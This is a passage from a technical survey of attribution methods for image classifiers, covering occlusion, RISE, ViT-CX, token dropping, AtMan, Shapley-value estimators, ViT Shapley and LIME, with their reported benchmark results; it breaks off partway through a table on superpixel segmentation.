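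Because CAAP tests each neighbourhood in an otherwise blank context, it also misses patches that matter only in combination with distant ones. In the earlier example, a patch raised the score from 0.5 to 0.88 by steering attention towards the object. A blank image has no object to steer attention towards, so the patch would score no higher there than a blank patch. Patching in the opposite direction, by replacing the steering patch's tokens with blank ones and keeping the rest of the photograph, could detect it. The attention weights would become equal again, and the score would fall by 0.38.

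## Hiding parts of the image and the problem of what replaces them

Most perturbation methods change the image or the tokens that enter the first layer, run the model again and record how the target score changes. CAAP instead makes its change inside the model. Perturbation methods need no gradients and no rule for dividing credit within an attention layer. Hiding a patch can change the score even if the patch matters only through its effect on attention. But an image can't have empty pixels, so hidden pixels must be given other values, and the model responds to those values as well as to the missing content.

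### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time, often in grey or black. If $x_{\setminus R}$ is the image with region $R$ covered, the region's attribution is the drop in score:

$$a_R = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$$

Petsiuk and colleagues tested a version that slides a 64 by 64 pixel square across a 224 by 224 image in steps of 8 pixels. If the square stays inside the image, it has 21 positions in each direction, so one map takes 441 runs of the model. A large square can't show which part of the object mattered, but a small one may leave enough of the object visible to keep the score high.

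RISE, their own method, hides many places at once. It fills a 7 by 7 grid with random zeros and ones, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with smooth transitions, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it. A pixel's attribution is the average score over the masks $M_i$ that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

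Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, both convolutional networks. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 in deletion and 0.727 in insertion, compared with 0.142 and 0.662 for the sliding square. It also beat Grad-CAM in both tests.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that a pixel's RISE score is the mean prediction when that pixel is included, if one ignores the smooth transitions. Irrelevant pixels therefore get nonzero scores. If the target score is 1 whenever one particular patch is visible and 0 otherwise, that patch gets 1 and every other patch gets 0.5, so only the differences within a RISE map carry information.

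Because RISE treats the model as a black box, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it as a control when comparing explanations across architectures. If a method designed for an architecture outperforms RISE, the paper attributes the advantage to the method's fit with that architecture. This inference is too quick, because a coarse grid or an unsuitable fill could also explain RISE's worse performance.

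### Necessary and sufficient evidence

A patch can be necessary for a high score without being sufficient on its own, and the reverse. Take an image with two patches that matter, A and B. In one model either patch alone gives a score of 1, and in another the score is 1 only if both are present:

| | Either patch is enough | Both patches are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when A is deleted from the full image | 0 | 1 |
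| Gain when A is inserted into a blank image | 1 | 0 |
| RISE score of A | 1 | 0.5 |
| RISE score of an irrelevant patch | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Suppose one model needs only one of two patches, A or B, to give its full score. Deleting A changes nothing because B is still there, while inserting A alone gives the full score. If a second model needs both patches, deleting A removes the whole score, and inserting A alone adds nothing. All four measurements are correct, but someone who only deleted patches would conclude that A doesn't matter to the first model, and someone who only inserted them would conclude the same about the second.

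RISE scores A 0.25 above an irrelevant patch in both models because its random masks sometimes show B and sometimes hide it. Shapley values average over such combinations more systematically. But RISE's margin shrinks as redundancy grows. If any one of ten patches were enough, A would still score 1, while an irrelevant patch would score 0.999. With 4,000 simple on-off masks, the number that show a given pixel varies by about 1.6% by chance. RISE's formula divides by the expected number, so this variation ends up in the map and hides the 0.001 difference.

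### Masks built from the model's own features

Redundancy is common in vision transformers. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViT-CX*, masked ImageNet validation images and found that a ViT-B/16's average score stayed above 0.9 for 20.95% of the images. For such images, a map that adds up the masks, weighted by their scores, mostly shows how often the masks left each pixel visible. ViT-CX therefore divides each pixel's total by how often the masks left it visible.

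ViT-CX makes its masks from the patch tokens. In the last layer of a ViT-B/16, each of the 768 token dimensions forms a 14 by 14 grid, which ViT-CX enlarges to the size of the image and rescales to values between 0 and 1. Most of these grids are alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, so the method merges similar ones into about 63 masks per image. It doesn't need a class token, so it also runs on Swin. It uses the tokens only to choose which regions to test and then hides pixels, so its scores don't assume that a token in a late layer still represents its patch. The choice of regions still limits the map, because a small cue can't stand out if no mask isolates it.

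In one example from Xie and colleagues, a mask hides a goldfish and leaves the background visible. Setting the hidden pixels to zero leaves a flat, fish-shaped silhouette, and the model still gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.973. When they added a little random noise to the hidden area, the probability fell to 0.005. The visible background was almost the same both times, so the choice of fill determined whether the background looked like nearly sufficient evidence for "goldfish" or almost none.

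ViT-CX scores each mask with this noise $\epsilon$ in the hidden area and then adds back whatever the noise costs on the unmasked image:

$$s = f(x \odot M + \epsilon) + \big[f(x) - f(x + \epsilon)\big]$$

For the goldfish mask, this gives 0.005 + (0.998 − 0.991) = 0.012. The correction assumes that noise affects a masked image as much as a whole one, which needn't be true.

In tests on 5,000 images, ViT-CX had the best deletion and insertion scores of the compared methods on all three transformers. An ablation on DeiT-B shows where the advantage came from:

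| Version | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, about 70 masks | 0.211 | 0.802 | 0.591 |
| All 768 masks, unmerged | 0.232 | 0.810 | 0.578 |
| Without noise | 0.281 | 0.742 | 0.461 |
| Without coverage correction | 0.303 | 0.727 | 0.424 |
| 5,000 random masks, both corrections | 0.323 | 0.734 | 0.411 |
| Without noise or coverage correction | 0.339 | 0.686 | 0.347 |

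Masks made from the model's own features did worse without the two corrections than random masks did with them. How the method filled and counted the hidden regions mattered about as much as which regions it hid.

### How fills mislead a model

Petsiuk and colleagues had already warned that a classifier might mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured how serious this problem is. The paper uses "missingness" to mean the absence of part of an input, and "missingness bias" to mean the error that arises when a model reacts to whatever replaces the missing part.

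One experiment removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet images, blacking them out for a ResNet-50 and dropping the matching tokens for a ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. The patches were removed in random order, from most to least salient, and from least to most salient. As the ResNet lost patches, it increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its prediction often changed even when the least salient patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The ViT kept its original prediction much longer, and its new predictions tended to be similar to the original. In one example, the ViT's prediction changed from flatworm to sea slug, while the ResNet's changed to jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling.

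A fill that resembles another class can distort an attribution map even if it leaves the evidence for the target unchanged. Suppose only two classes matter, and the logits are 5 for "dog" and 0 for "crossword puzzle", which gives "dog" a probability of 0.99. If filling parts of the background with black squares raises the "crossword puzzle" logit to 7, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.12 although its logit hasn't changed. An occlusion map based on probabilities would mark the background as important for recognising the dog. Using the "dog" logit instead avoids this error, but the fill can change that logit too.

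Other fills did not solve the problem. The dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave results much like black. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise many images that were blurred all over, so blurring does not fully remove the evidence it should hide.

The two networks differ in both architecture and how patches are removed, so comparing them does not show how much each difference affects the bias. In an additional experiment, Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for the ViT-S as well. It still showed far less bias than the ResNet, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Much of the transformer's advantage therefore comes from the network itself.

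### Are dropped tokens neutral?

To drop a patch from a ViT-B/16, the software computes all 196 patch tokens and adds their position vectors, then deletes the unwanted tokens before the first layer. The remaining tokens keep their original positions. Attention works with any number of tokens, so nothing has to fill the gap. This method removes exactly the intended region only when that region is made up of whole patches. Jain and colleagues dropped every token that a removed region touched, so removing a 16 by 16 pixel square that straddled four patches would take out a 32 by 32 pixel area.

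The best evidence that dropping patches is close to neutral comes from training new versions of both networks on images with half the patches removed. The new ResNet was far less likely to change its prediction when patches disappeared, whereas the new ViT behaved almost the same as the original. An ordinary ViT thus seems to handle missing tokens about as well as one trained with tokens missing. But the comparison measures how often predictions change across many images, so it could miss the shifts in a single image's score that make up an attribution map.

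*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) repeats the claim that dropping tokens avoids missingness bias. In its examples, ViTs correctly classify partly masked images without the hidden tokens, while a ResNet-50 picks plausible but wrong classes. These examples support the view that transformers cope well with missing tokens, but they don't compare dropping tokens with filling in the hidden regions on the same transformer. The score can also change even when the predicted class is correct.

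We have reason to expect some effect because softmax redistributes the attention that a dropped token would have received. In the earlier example of a blank patch that competed with the object for attention, dropping the patch would raise the score from 0.5 to 1, but painting it black would leave a token that could still receive attention. The two procedures can therefore give different results for the same patch. The remaining position vectors also indicate which positions are missing. If the tokens covering a goldfish are dropped, the gap keeps the fish's outline at the resolution of the patch grid, and a model could in principle respond to that outline. Some models also use background tokens to store information about the whole image. Dropping one of these tokens might remove storage as well as the patch's content, unless the model can use another position instead.

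### Sampling tokens

Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, built an attribution method on token dropping. Transformer Input Sampling, or TIS, collects the patch tokens from every layer and groups their entries into 1,024 maps by clustering. For each map it keeps the 98 tokens with the highest values, half of the total, and runs the model on those and the class token alone. If $w_m$ is the resulting probability of the target class and $M_{jm}$ is 1 when sample $m$ includes patch $j$, the patch's score is

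$$\text{TIS}_j = \frac{\sum_m w_m M_{jm}}{\sum_m M_{jm}}$$

This is the RISE average, except that it drops tokens instead of blacking out pixels and divides by the actual coverage. Unlike RISE, it uses the model's features to choose its samples, so patches with similar content tend to be kept or dropped together. Two patches that appeared in the same samples would get identical scores, even if only one of them mattered.

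The researchers tested TIS on 5,000 ImageNet images, using four different fills in the insertion and deletion tests. These are the differences between the insertion and deletion scores on DeiT-Base:

| Method | Mean colour | Blur | Black | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| ViT-CX | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| RISE | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
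| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The fill can change which method scores best, as well as what a map shows. TIS leads by about 0.1 with three of the fills, even though the tests alter pixels and TIS never does. With blur, Integrated Gradients comes first. Its insertion score alone rises from 0.32, the lowest in the comparison, to 0.68, the highest, when the starting image is blurred instead of uniformly coloured. Its maps consist of scattered points, and a blurred image already contains the coarse shapes that these points lack.

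An image of a bird shows how much a map can depend on the choice of target score. Its label is "kite", but the model gives "bald eagle" a probability of 0.998 and "kite" only 0.0004. The TIS map for "bald eagle" highlights the bird, while the map for "kite" highlights the background. Englebert and colleagues take this as proof that the method is highly class-specific, but a simpler reading is that hiding the bird removes the evidence for "bald eagle" and so leaves more probability for every other class. When they used logits instead of softmax probabilities, they could get the map for the labelled class to highlight the bird, but the maps became less class-specific.

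TIS gave good results even with 128 samples instead of 1,024, and each forward pass processes only half the tokens. It can't run directly on Swin or similar transformers that merge patches between layers.

### Turning attention down

AtMan leaves all the tokens in place and changes how much attention they receive. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) designed it for large models that generate text, including text about images, where storing the values needed to compute gradients would more than double memory use. In every head and layer, AtMan takes the query-key scores that determine how much attention a chosen token receives and multiplies them by 0.1 before the softmax. The token's attribution is the resulting increase in the model's loss on the target words.

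Suppressing one image token often changes little, because neighbouring tokens show the same object. AtMan therefore suppresses similar tokens together. If $s_{ik}$ is the cosine similarity between tokens $i$ and $k$ at the input, and it is at least 0.7, the scores for token $k$ are multiplied by

$$1 - 0.9\,s_{ik}$$

A token with a similarity of 0.8 keeps 28% of its scores. This handles cases where either of two patches is enough on its own, provided the model represents them similarly. If a dog's face and its collar were each enough to identify it, AtMan could still miss both.

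The multiplication doesn't always suppress a token. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and each gets half the attention. Multiplying one score by 0.1 reduces it to 0.2 and lowers that token's share to 0.14, as intended. If both scores are −2, each token again gets half, but multiplying one score by 0.1 gives −0.2 and raises that token's share to 0.86. Setting the attention to zero would avoid this, but Deiseroth and colleagues found that masking tokens entirely gave unsatisfactory results.

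The AtMan paper evaluated the method on MAGMA, a model that describes images, by comparing AtMan's maps with object outlines in 27,871 OpenImages photographs. AtMan's mean average precision was 65.5, against 60.5 for Integrated Gradients and 58.3 for Transformer Attribution. The labelled objects covered 56% of the image on average, so even a random map should score near 56. This is evidence of modest localisation in a text-generating model, but doesn't establish how faithful AtMan would be on a ViT classifier.

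### How the methods fared later

Izadi and colleagues included RISE and ViT-CX, but not TIS or AtMan, in their comparison with CAAP. These are the insertion scores minus the deletion scores on "Base" models, in points:

| Method | ViT-B | CLIP-B | DINOv2-B | DeiT3-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 24.20 | 3.10 | 24.07 | 17.09 |
| ViT-CX | 28.47 | 21.00 | 30.41 | 26.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.15 | −2.53 | 32.53 | 32.13 |
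| Corrected gradients | 27.88 | 27.62 | 24.34 | 34.22 |
| CAAP | 32.15 | 35.32 | 41.38 | 34.74 |

ViT-CX beats RISE on all four models, which agrees with the original study, but it no longer beats Grad-CAM on every model. On the largest DeiT3 model, RISE scores −8.13, so its ranking there is worse than a random one by this measure. Mehri and colleagues worried that perturbation methods gain an advantage from resembling the deletion test. Any such advantage seems limited, because corrected gradients, which don't hide any of the image, outscore RISE on every model in the table and ViT-CX on two of them.

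The same researchers also compared their simpler method, which inserts a 3 by 3 block of patches into a blank image, with deleting the block from the photograph. Inserting worked better on the four large vision transformers, with differences of 13.9 to 31.5 points, versus 10.9 to 20.4 for deleting. Deleting worked better on four convolutional networks, with differences of 41.9 to 47.5 points, versus 22.7 to 33.5 for inserting. Redundancy would explain why single deletions reveal little on transformers. Missingness bias would explain why inserting a fragment into a blank image reveals so little on convolutional networks, and Izadi and colleagues likewise suggest that such images are too unlike the networks' training data.

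### Effects on altered images and on natural ones

A perturbation score measures the model's actual response to a changed image. The model gave "goldfish" 0.973 with a flat silhouette and 0.005 with a noisy one. Neither number depends on a linear approximation or a rule for splitting credit, so both have a firmer basis than most gradient or attention maps. But each number applies to one particular replacement, and a reader usually wants to know how the model would respond to an ordinary photograph without the object, where grass or a sofa would fill the space.

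One way to check whether a map depends on the fill is to repeat the calculation with several fills. Jain and colleagues did this with eight fill colours for LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the scores of many randomly masked images, and measured how much the top patches agreed. For the ResNet, maps of the same image agreed barely more than random maps would. When the hidden patches' tokens were dropped instead of filled, the ViT's maps agreed perfectly, but this can't show that the maps are right, because the colour no longer enters the calculation.

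The researchers also removed people from 21,634 photographs in MS-COCO, a collection with many labelled objects per image, and checked whether the models still recognised the other objects. The ViT's predictions changed less than the ResNet's. This seems to favour dropping tokens, but a model may legitimately use a person's posture to recognise a skateboard, and its prediction should then change when the person is removed. To decide which predictions were right, the researchers would need photographs of the same scenes without the people.

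## Sharing credit among patches with Shapley values

Deleting or inserting a patch measures its effect alongside a single set of other visible patches, whereas the Shapley value averages that effect over all such sets. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For an image classifier, the players are the $d$ patches, and the winnings of a subset $S$ are the target score $v(S)$ when the model sees only those patches.

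To picture the calculation, reveal the patches one at a time in random order and note how much the score rises when patch $i$ appears. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of all patches. The values add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, the score for the whole image minus the score for an empty one (efficiency). Two patches that add the same amount to every subset get equal values (symmetry), and a patch that never changes the score gets zero (dummy). If one score is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs (linearity).

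Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy all four axioms for a given $v$. Hiding the patches differently changes $v$ and therefore the map, and the new map also satisfies all four axioms.

### Redundancy, joint need and steering

In the earlier example with patches A and B, the Shapley value of A is the same for both models:

| | Either patch is enough | Both patches are needed |
|---|---|---|
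| Gain when A appears first | 1 | 0 |
| Gain when A appears second | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction of A and B | −1 | +1 |

This divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't show whether hiding A alone would change anything. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) split $v$ into an odd part, which changes sign when the visible and hidden patches swap places, and an even part, which stays the same. They prove that the Shapley values depend only on the odd part. The two models in the table differ only in the even part, so even exact Shapley values can't distinguish them.

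Interaction indices can distinguish redundant patches from patches that are needed together. For two patches, the interaction is $v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\emptyset)$, which is negative when the patches are redundant and positive when both are needed together. With more patches, an index averages this difference over subsets of the other patches. *MultiSHAP* (2025) computes such an index between image patches and the words of a text.

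Researchers haven't settled on one index, however. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recounts that the original version from 1999 did not satisfy efficiency, and that later versions restored it in different ways. There are also many more values to estimate and read, since 196 patches form 19,110 pairs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) estimates pairwise interactions for CLIP vision transformers using 1,000 to 100,000 model calls per image and caption. Its units are 60 to 72 patches and words, far fewer than the patches in a ViT-B/16.

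Shapley values detect a patch that acts only through attention. In the earlier example, the class token divided its attention equally between an object patch and a blank one, for a score of 0.5, and CP-LRP gave the blank patch zero. Suppose the software drops hidden tokens and the score is zero without the object. The object then gets $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$, and the blank patch gets $(0 - 0.5)/2 = -0.25$ for drawing attention away from it.

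The third patch, which steered attention to the object, has a Shapley value of about 0.13. Adding it raises the score by 0.38, to 0.88, but only when both other patches are already visible, which happens in a third of the orders. AttnLRP could assign it about 0.05.

### Estimating the values from samples

A ViT-B/16 has 196 patches and therefore $2^{196}$ subsets, or about $10^{59}$, so software can only sample them. Permutation sampling adds patches in random orders and averages each patch's gains, but one order takes 197 runs of the model and yields one measurement per patch.

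KernelSHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses each run for all the patches at once. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the scores of partly hidden images. It chooses the weights so that, with every subset included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{0<|S|<d} \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\Big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

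subject to $\sum_i \phi_i = v(D) - v(\emptyset)$. The weights are largest for subsets that are almost empty or almost complete. In both two-patch cases, the best fit is 0.5 for each patch. It underestimates the score of a single patch by 0.5 when either is enough, and overestimates it by 0.5 when both are needed.

Sampling each subset together with its complement improves the estimates and takes little extra computation. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove in *PolySHAP* that KernelSHAP with these pairs gives the same estimates as a fit that also includes every pairwise interaction. The result about odd and even parts explains why. Pairing separates the even part from the odd part, so the even part can't affect the estimate.

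Even so, the usual number of samples is too small for a vision transformer. In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) ran KernelSHAP twice on the same images with 500 samples each, using a CLIP model with only 49 patches. The number of patches in both top tens, divided by the number in either, was 0.211. That corresponds to about 3.5 shared patches, where two random choices would share about 2. A map from a single run of this length is therefore mostly noise for individual patches.

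Newer estimators reduce the error for the same number of runs. OddSHAP, from Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, adds the strongest odd-order interactions to the regression. They tested it on a vision transformer with the image divided into 16 blocks, so they could compute the true Shapley values from all 65,536 subsets. With 1,705 runs, OddSHAP's mean squared error was $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$, compared with $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for an improved KernelSHAP. RegressionMSR, which first fits decision trees to the scores, had a slightly lower error of $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$.

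Another method in that comparison assumes no interactions among five or more units. It did well on most of the decision-tree models but had about 15 times the error of the improved KernelSHAP on the vision transformer. This suggests that a transformer's output depends jointly on many parts of an image, which makes its Shapley values harder to estimate. It is unclear how much of OddSHAP's gain would remain with 196 patches, since it needs about 2,000 runs before it can include any interactions.

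### ViT Shapley

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) introduces ViT Shapley, a two-stage method that avoids sampling for each new image by training a second network to predict the Shapley values.

The first stage prepares the classifier for missing patches. The software blocks attention to hidden tokens in every layer, which has the same effect as dropping them. Without further training, predictions changed little when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but drifted as more were removed. Shapley values require scores for images with nearly all patches missing, so Covert and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the classifier, called the surrogate, to reproduce the original's full-image prediction from a random subset of patches.

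In the second stage, they train an explainer, another vision transformer that outputs one value per patch for each class. Its loss is the KernelSHAP regression, averaged over training images and random subsets, so training needs no precomputed Shapley values. *FastSHAP* (2021) introduced this approach. After each prediction, the software spreads any difference between the sum of the values and the required total equally over the patches.

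The experiments used ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes), MURA (X-rays of bones and joints) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog). The table shows some of the ten competing methods on ViT-Base. Higher is better for insertion and lower for deletion:

| Method | ImageNette, insertion | ImageNette, deletion | MURA, insertion | MURA, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |
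| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.692 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |

ViT Shapley leads in all four columns, by the widest margin in deletion on MURA. The insertion scores on ImageNette barely distinguish the methods because even a random order reaches 0.951. On Pets, ViT Shapley clearly leads in deletion but only ties with RISE in insertion (0.945 against 0.946). Its advantage is larger for classes other than the correct one. On ImageNette, its average insertion score for those classes is 0.093, against 0.023 for RISE.

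ViT Shapley did worse than several competing methods in one test, in which the researchers removed the patches each method ranked most important and retrained the classifier on what was left. Removing the patches chosen by those competitors caused a larger loss of accuracy. Covert and colleagues suspect that the holes left by ViT Shapley reveal the object's shape and position. In support of this, ViT Shapley did best for small numbers of removed patches when they retrained without position vectors.

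Training the explainer took 19 hours on ImageNette and 60 hours on MURA with two graphics cards. Afterwards, it computed the values for all ten ImageNette classes in 10 milliseconds per image, while RISE needed about 8 seconds. Training an explainer therefore saves time for someone who has to explain thousands of images, but not a handful.

### The surrogate is another model

ViT Shapley explains the surrogate, and the two can depend on different things. With ideal training, the surrogate's output for a partly hidden image is the original model's average prediction over all images that share the visible patches:

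$$g(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid x_S\big]$$

Covert and colleagues consider this desirable because it is the best possible guess from partial information. But it also lets the surrogate infer hidden patches from visible ones. Suppose a classifier responds only to snow, like the one in the husky experiment, and half the images show wolves on snow while the rest show huskies without snow. With all patches hidden, the ideal surrogate gives "wolf" a probability of 0.5. With only the wolf's face visible, it gives 1, because a wolf's face always comes with snow. It also gives 1 when only the snow is visible and when both are. The face and the snow therefore each get a Shapley value of 0.25, even though the classifier doesn't use the face.

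If the software instead replaced hidden patches with a fixed, snow-free fill, the snow would get 1 and the face 0. These values are faithful to the classifier, but computing them requires showing it unnatural images. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco list both versions as standard ways to define $v$. A conditional average helps show which parts of an image carry information about the prediction, but it can hide mistakes like the classifier's reliance on snow from an engineer looking for them.

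The insertion and deletion scores in the table can't reveal this problem, because Covert and colleagues computed them on the surrogate too. They also tested classifiers trained with missing patches from the start, which need no surrogate. ViT Shapley still performed best on these, with a deletion score of 0.736 against 0.793 for RISE. Training a classifier this way avoids the problem, but a post-hoc method usually has to explain a model that someone else has already trained.

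*Gnothi Seauton* (2024) points out that if fine-tuning for explanations changes the classifier, the explanations may not describe the original model. Its method, AutoGnothi, freezes the classifier and attaches two small side networks, a surrogate and an explainer. On ViT-Base, the explainer has 2.4 million trainable parameters instead of 105 million and needs 77% less memory for training. The classifier's predictions stay the same, whereas training one network for both tasks lowered accuracy by 4%. But the Shapley values still come from a surrogate's responses to hidden patches, so freezing the classifier doesn't solve the snow problem.

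AutoGnothi scored slightly better than ViT Shapley in deletion on ImageNette, where lower is better, with 0.795 against 0.812. The original ViT Shapley study reported 0.691 on the same dataset and model size. Since each paper trained its own networks and measured deletion on surrogates, scores from different papers aren't comparable.

### Errors in learned explainers

The explainer adds its own error. Covert and colleagues compared it with KernelSHAP on 100 images, running KernelSHAP until its estimates converged, which took 30 minutes to 2 hours per image. The correlation between the two methods' estimates was nearly 0.8 for the correct class and nearly 0.7 for the others. The KernelSHAP maps had a deletion score of 0.589, compared with 0.691 for ViT Shapley. Lower is better, so more accurate estimates would probably give better maps. However, KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model runs to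 match the explainer's accuracy, or 40,000 with paired samples.

Covert and colleagues also prove that the average error is at most $\sqrt{2H_{d-1}(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the explainer's loss, $\mathcal{L}^*$ the loss of the exact Shapley values, and $H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}$. The theorem justifies the training method, but nobody knows $\mathcal{L}^*$ in practice, and a small average error doesn't rule out a large one on a particular image. *Selective Explanations* (2024) addresses that risk by estimating which learned explanations are likely to be poor and combining those with explanations estimated by sampling.

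Learned explainers can also reduce noise. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trains them on inaccurate estimates that are quick to compute and finds that their predictions are more accurate than existing approximations that use the same amount of computation, unless the noise is too high. Yoshikawa and colleagues trained a CLIP model to output KernelSHAP maps along with its predictions. They then subtracted the weights of a version trained without the maps and added the difference to classifiers for ten other datasets. The resulting maps had a top-ten overlap of 0.279 with the KernelSHAP maps for those classifiers, compared with 0.211 for a second KernelSHAP run.

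Some of that agreement doesn't depend on the image. When the researchers shuffled the training maps so that each photograph was paired with another photograph's map, they still obtained 96% of the improvement in rank correlation. The model had apparently learned where important patches tend to lie. Shuffling preserved only 57% of the improvement in finding the most important patch, so the model did learn something about individual images from the real maps. The method also alters the classifier, and Yoshikawa and colleagues recommend KernelSHAP when that isn't acceptable.

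### Objections to the Shapley value itself

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that dividing credit fairly among features is the wrong problem to solve. The axioms have mathematical consequences that people may not want in an explanation, and Shapley values don't match what people expect to learn from one. Surrogates and interaction indices address parts of this objection, but they don't show that users need a fair division. An engineer who wants to know whether the classifier would still recognise a dog without its collar can test this directly by masking the collar and running the classifier again.

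An attribution can also satisfy every axiom and still describe the model badly if $v$ is poorly chosen. According to work cited in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), attention flow, a slower method related to attention rollout, consists of Shapley values. Covert and colleagues object that attention flow treats the influence of each input as additive and so ignores interactions.

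*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) criticizes Shapley values more formally. It defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, and shows that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant one has zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can rank above relevant ones for Boolean functions with any number of variables.

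A feature can be irrelevant by this definition and still have a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose a model answers "dog" if it detects a face or a collar, each of which appears in half of all images, independently of the other. A photograph shows a face but no collar. The face guarantees the answer, so the missing collar is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is still −1/8, because learning that there is no collar lowers the probability of "dog" from 3/4 to 1/2 if the face is still hidden. It seems reasonable for an average over contexts to include this effect, so a nonzero value for an irrelevant feature is not in itself a fault.

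A Shapley value of zero is harder to defend when the feature can guarantee the prediction, since a user would take it to mean that the feature doesn't matter. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the Shapley average includes subsets of features that an explanation shouldn't count. The proofs don't show how often image classifiers produce such cases.

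## Explaining with image segments and learned masks

Shapley values are hard to estimate for a ViT-B/16 because its 196 patches form about $10^{59}$ subsets. Dividing the image into 12 regions instead gives $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, about as many as the masks RISE used on VGG16. The model can be run on every subset, so the Shapley values have no sampling error for the chosen regions and method of hiding them. The same runs also give the interactions between all 66 pairs of regions. A set of 12 scores is also much easier to read than one of 196.

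Each added region doubles the number of runs, so the saving disappears quickly. With 20 regions, the model must run more than a million times. Most methods use a segmentation algorithm to set the region boundaries. It divides the image into connected areas called segments, usually without access to the model being explained.

### LIME's linear fit

LIME, the method that *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced, needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs. For an image, it works as follows:

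1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into superpixels, which are small segments of similar pixels.
2. LIME makes many copies of the image. In each copy it keeps a random set of superpixels and greys out the rest.
3. It runs the model on every copy $z$ and records the target score $f(z)$.
4. It gives each copy a weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the original image $x$, so copies close to the original count most.
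5. It selects a limited number of superpixels with Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and fits a linear model to the scores with those superpixels alone:

$$\min_w \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2$$

The vector $z'$ contains a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each grey one. The coefficients $w$ are the attributions. The researchers kept ten superpixels when they explained an Inception network, and one explanation took about ten minutes.

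The width $\sigma$ affects what the attributions mean. The two models from the earlier sections, one that needs either of two patches and one that needs both, show this when the fit includes a constant term. If all copies have equal weight, each patch gets 0.5 in both models, the same as its Shapley value. If the weights fall off very steeply, each patch gets nearly 0 in the first model and nearly 1 in the second, close to the drop in output when that patch alone is deleted from the full image. Two LIME maps with different widths can therefore disagree even if both fits are accurate.

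An advantage of LIME is that its error can be measured. *Why Should I Trust You?* suggests checking how well the linear model predicts the scores of the masked copies and showing the result to the user. A large error would suggest that the superpixels interact. The paper also notes that superpixels can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The colour covers the whole image, so hiding individual regions does not isolate it.

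### One network, different segments

A different segmentation can give a different explanation of the same prediction. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 to detect malaria in images of blood cells and ran LIME with four segmentation algorithms. For 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly, they compared LIME's top superpixel with the area that people had marked as the sign of infection. The table gives the shared area divided by the combined area:

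| Segmentation algorithm | Overlap with marked area |
|---|---|
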